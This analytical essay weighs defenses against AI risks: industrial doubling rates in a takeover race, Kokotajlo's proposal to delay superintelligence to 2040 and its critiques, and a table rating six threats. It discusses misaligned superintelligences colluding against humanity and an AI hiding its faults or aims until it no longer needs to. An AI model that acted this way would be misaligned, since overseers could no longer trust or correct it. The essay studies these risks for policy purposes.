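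Davidson thinks a defender six months behind the leading AI could cope. This depends on how quickly the leader could build the machines for a physical takeover. If industrial capacity doubles every year, a defender six months behind has 71 percent of the leader's capacity. If it doubles every month, the defender has less than 2 percent. Davidson's argument is therefore strong if factories and mines keep growing at roughly familiar rates, but weak if robots can build more robots very quickly.

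Having several superintelligences might not solve the problem. Finnveden feared that if all of them were misaligned, they would cooperate against humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson replied that one of the AIs could do better by informing on the others. He added that people can offer deals backed by courts, whereas AIs planning a coup can't so easily enforce their promises to each other. Finnveden doubted that humans would make a generous enough offer. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals and that humans might not.

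Decentralized defense has to work without a chokepoint, and here the chokepoint is the supply of trustworthy AI. Separate defenders can choose their own filters and software, but those choices may give them little protection if all the best designs come from one untrustworthy source. Buterin accepts much of this. He writes that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else roughly keeps up, which is why he wants the technology to spread. The hardest objection to answer is Demski's, that even thousands of companies might build AIs with the same faults if they all used similar methods and data.

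### The proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, drew the opposite conclusion about what governments should rely on. Its *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo, quoted in Axios' *First look*, says the delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence would bring.

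The plan aims to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and each improvement makes the next one faster. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain how the agreement would work in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would verify this. About 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare and inspect. Companies would publish their research methods so that outsiders could check them and competitors could catch up. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at AI that outperforms the best human experts, and the pause could last as long as alignment remained unsolved.

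Kokotajlo wants the extra years because a capable AI may hide its faults until it no longer needs to, and trial and error would then reveal them too late to correct. If people could verify that human-level AIs were trustworthy, he would use them to help work out how to make their successors safe.

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree more than their policy conclusions suggest. Buterin also favors slowing superintelligence through a treaty on advanced hardware, and Plan A is designed to avoid giving one company or country a monopoly. They differ mainly on what would happen without the treaty. Buterin thinks better defenses can reduce the leading AI's ability to destroy everyone else. Kokotajlo believes offense generally beats defense with advanced AI, so he makes international limits the main protection.

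Plan A also has serious problems. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team that proposed it gives something like it only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* supports the basic idea but warns that the delay could make a later failure worse. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040 while companies refrained from using it for runaway research. The project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the delay could take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

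The plan would place each power's data centers where the other could destroy them if it discovered cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would do so. If China destroyed the American data centers, for example, it would expect to lose its own, and the Americans might already have copied their best models elsewhere. Forethought leans toward limiting new chips and data centers first, while allowing software to improve slowly, because it is easier to add hardware later than to persuade people to destroy it.

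There may also be less time than the plan assumes. AI Futures Project (2026) forecast on November 10 that the intelligence explosion would come in 2027 after all. Physical defenses that take years to install could not be ready by then, and neither could a treaty that governments had barely begun to discuss.

### Where the six threats fall

Hardening could handle only two threats with almost no coordination: fraud, and cybercrime against organizations with enough money and skill to defend themselves. Protecting poorer organizations and infrastructure, and defending against non-contagious attacks, requires shared funding, standards or controls on materials, but not necessarily control of AI. Some limit on access still seems necessary for pandemics and takeover.

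| Threat | Damage limited and recoverable? | Safe despite weak members? | Defense ready in time? | Useful feedback? | Works without a chokepoint? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Yes for society (decisive) | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Little coordination |
| Ordinary cybercrime | Usually | Only on separate networks | Depends on resources (decisive) | Yes | Yes | Coordination for poorer defenders |
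| Simultaneous infrastructure attacks | Only if systems can be isolated and restarted (decisive) | No | Uncertain | Limited | Mostly | Standards, drills and shared spares |
| Non-contagious chemical or biological attacks | Limited, though deadly (decisive) | Partly | Partly | Very little | No, some materials need control | Policing and controls on materials |
| Engineered pandemic | Not with present defenses | Partly | No (decisive) | Very little | No, screening matters | Screening and some limit on AI access |
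| AI takeover | No | Uncertain | Only if takeover is slow | Unreliable, since an AI may hide its aims | No, defenders need trustworthy AI (decisive) | Limits on the most advanced development |

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study would probably put more responsibility on developers than the table does. They rated general-purpose AI developers and governments as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks they considered, and members of the public as at most moderately responsible. One participant objected that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Several argued that preventing harm at its source is better than reacting in many separate places.

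Narayanan and Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion about misuse, because a developer often can't tell whether a request is part of a crime. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since a government can fulfill a responsibility to protect a hospital by paying for its security, without deciding who may use AI. The panel judged who ought to act and did not compare hardening with restrictions on models.

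Better defenses could also move a threat to a group that needs fewer restrictions. If realistic trials showed that affordable air cleaning and rapid tests could stop a highly contagious disease, and most buildings had them, limits on biological advice from AI would matter much less. Before the threat of AI takeover could move, people would need a reliable way to tell whether the AI designing their defenses was on their side.
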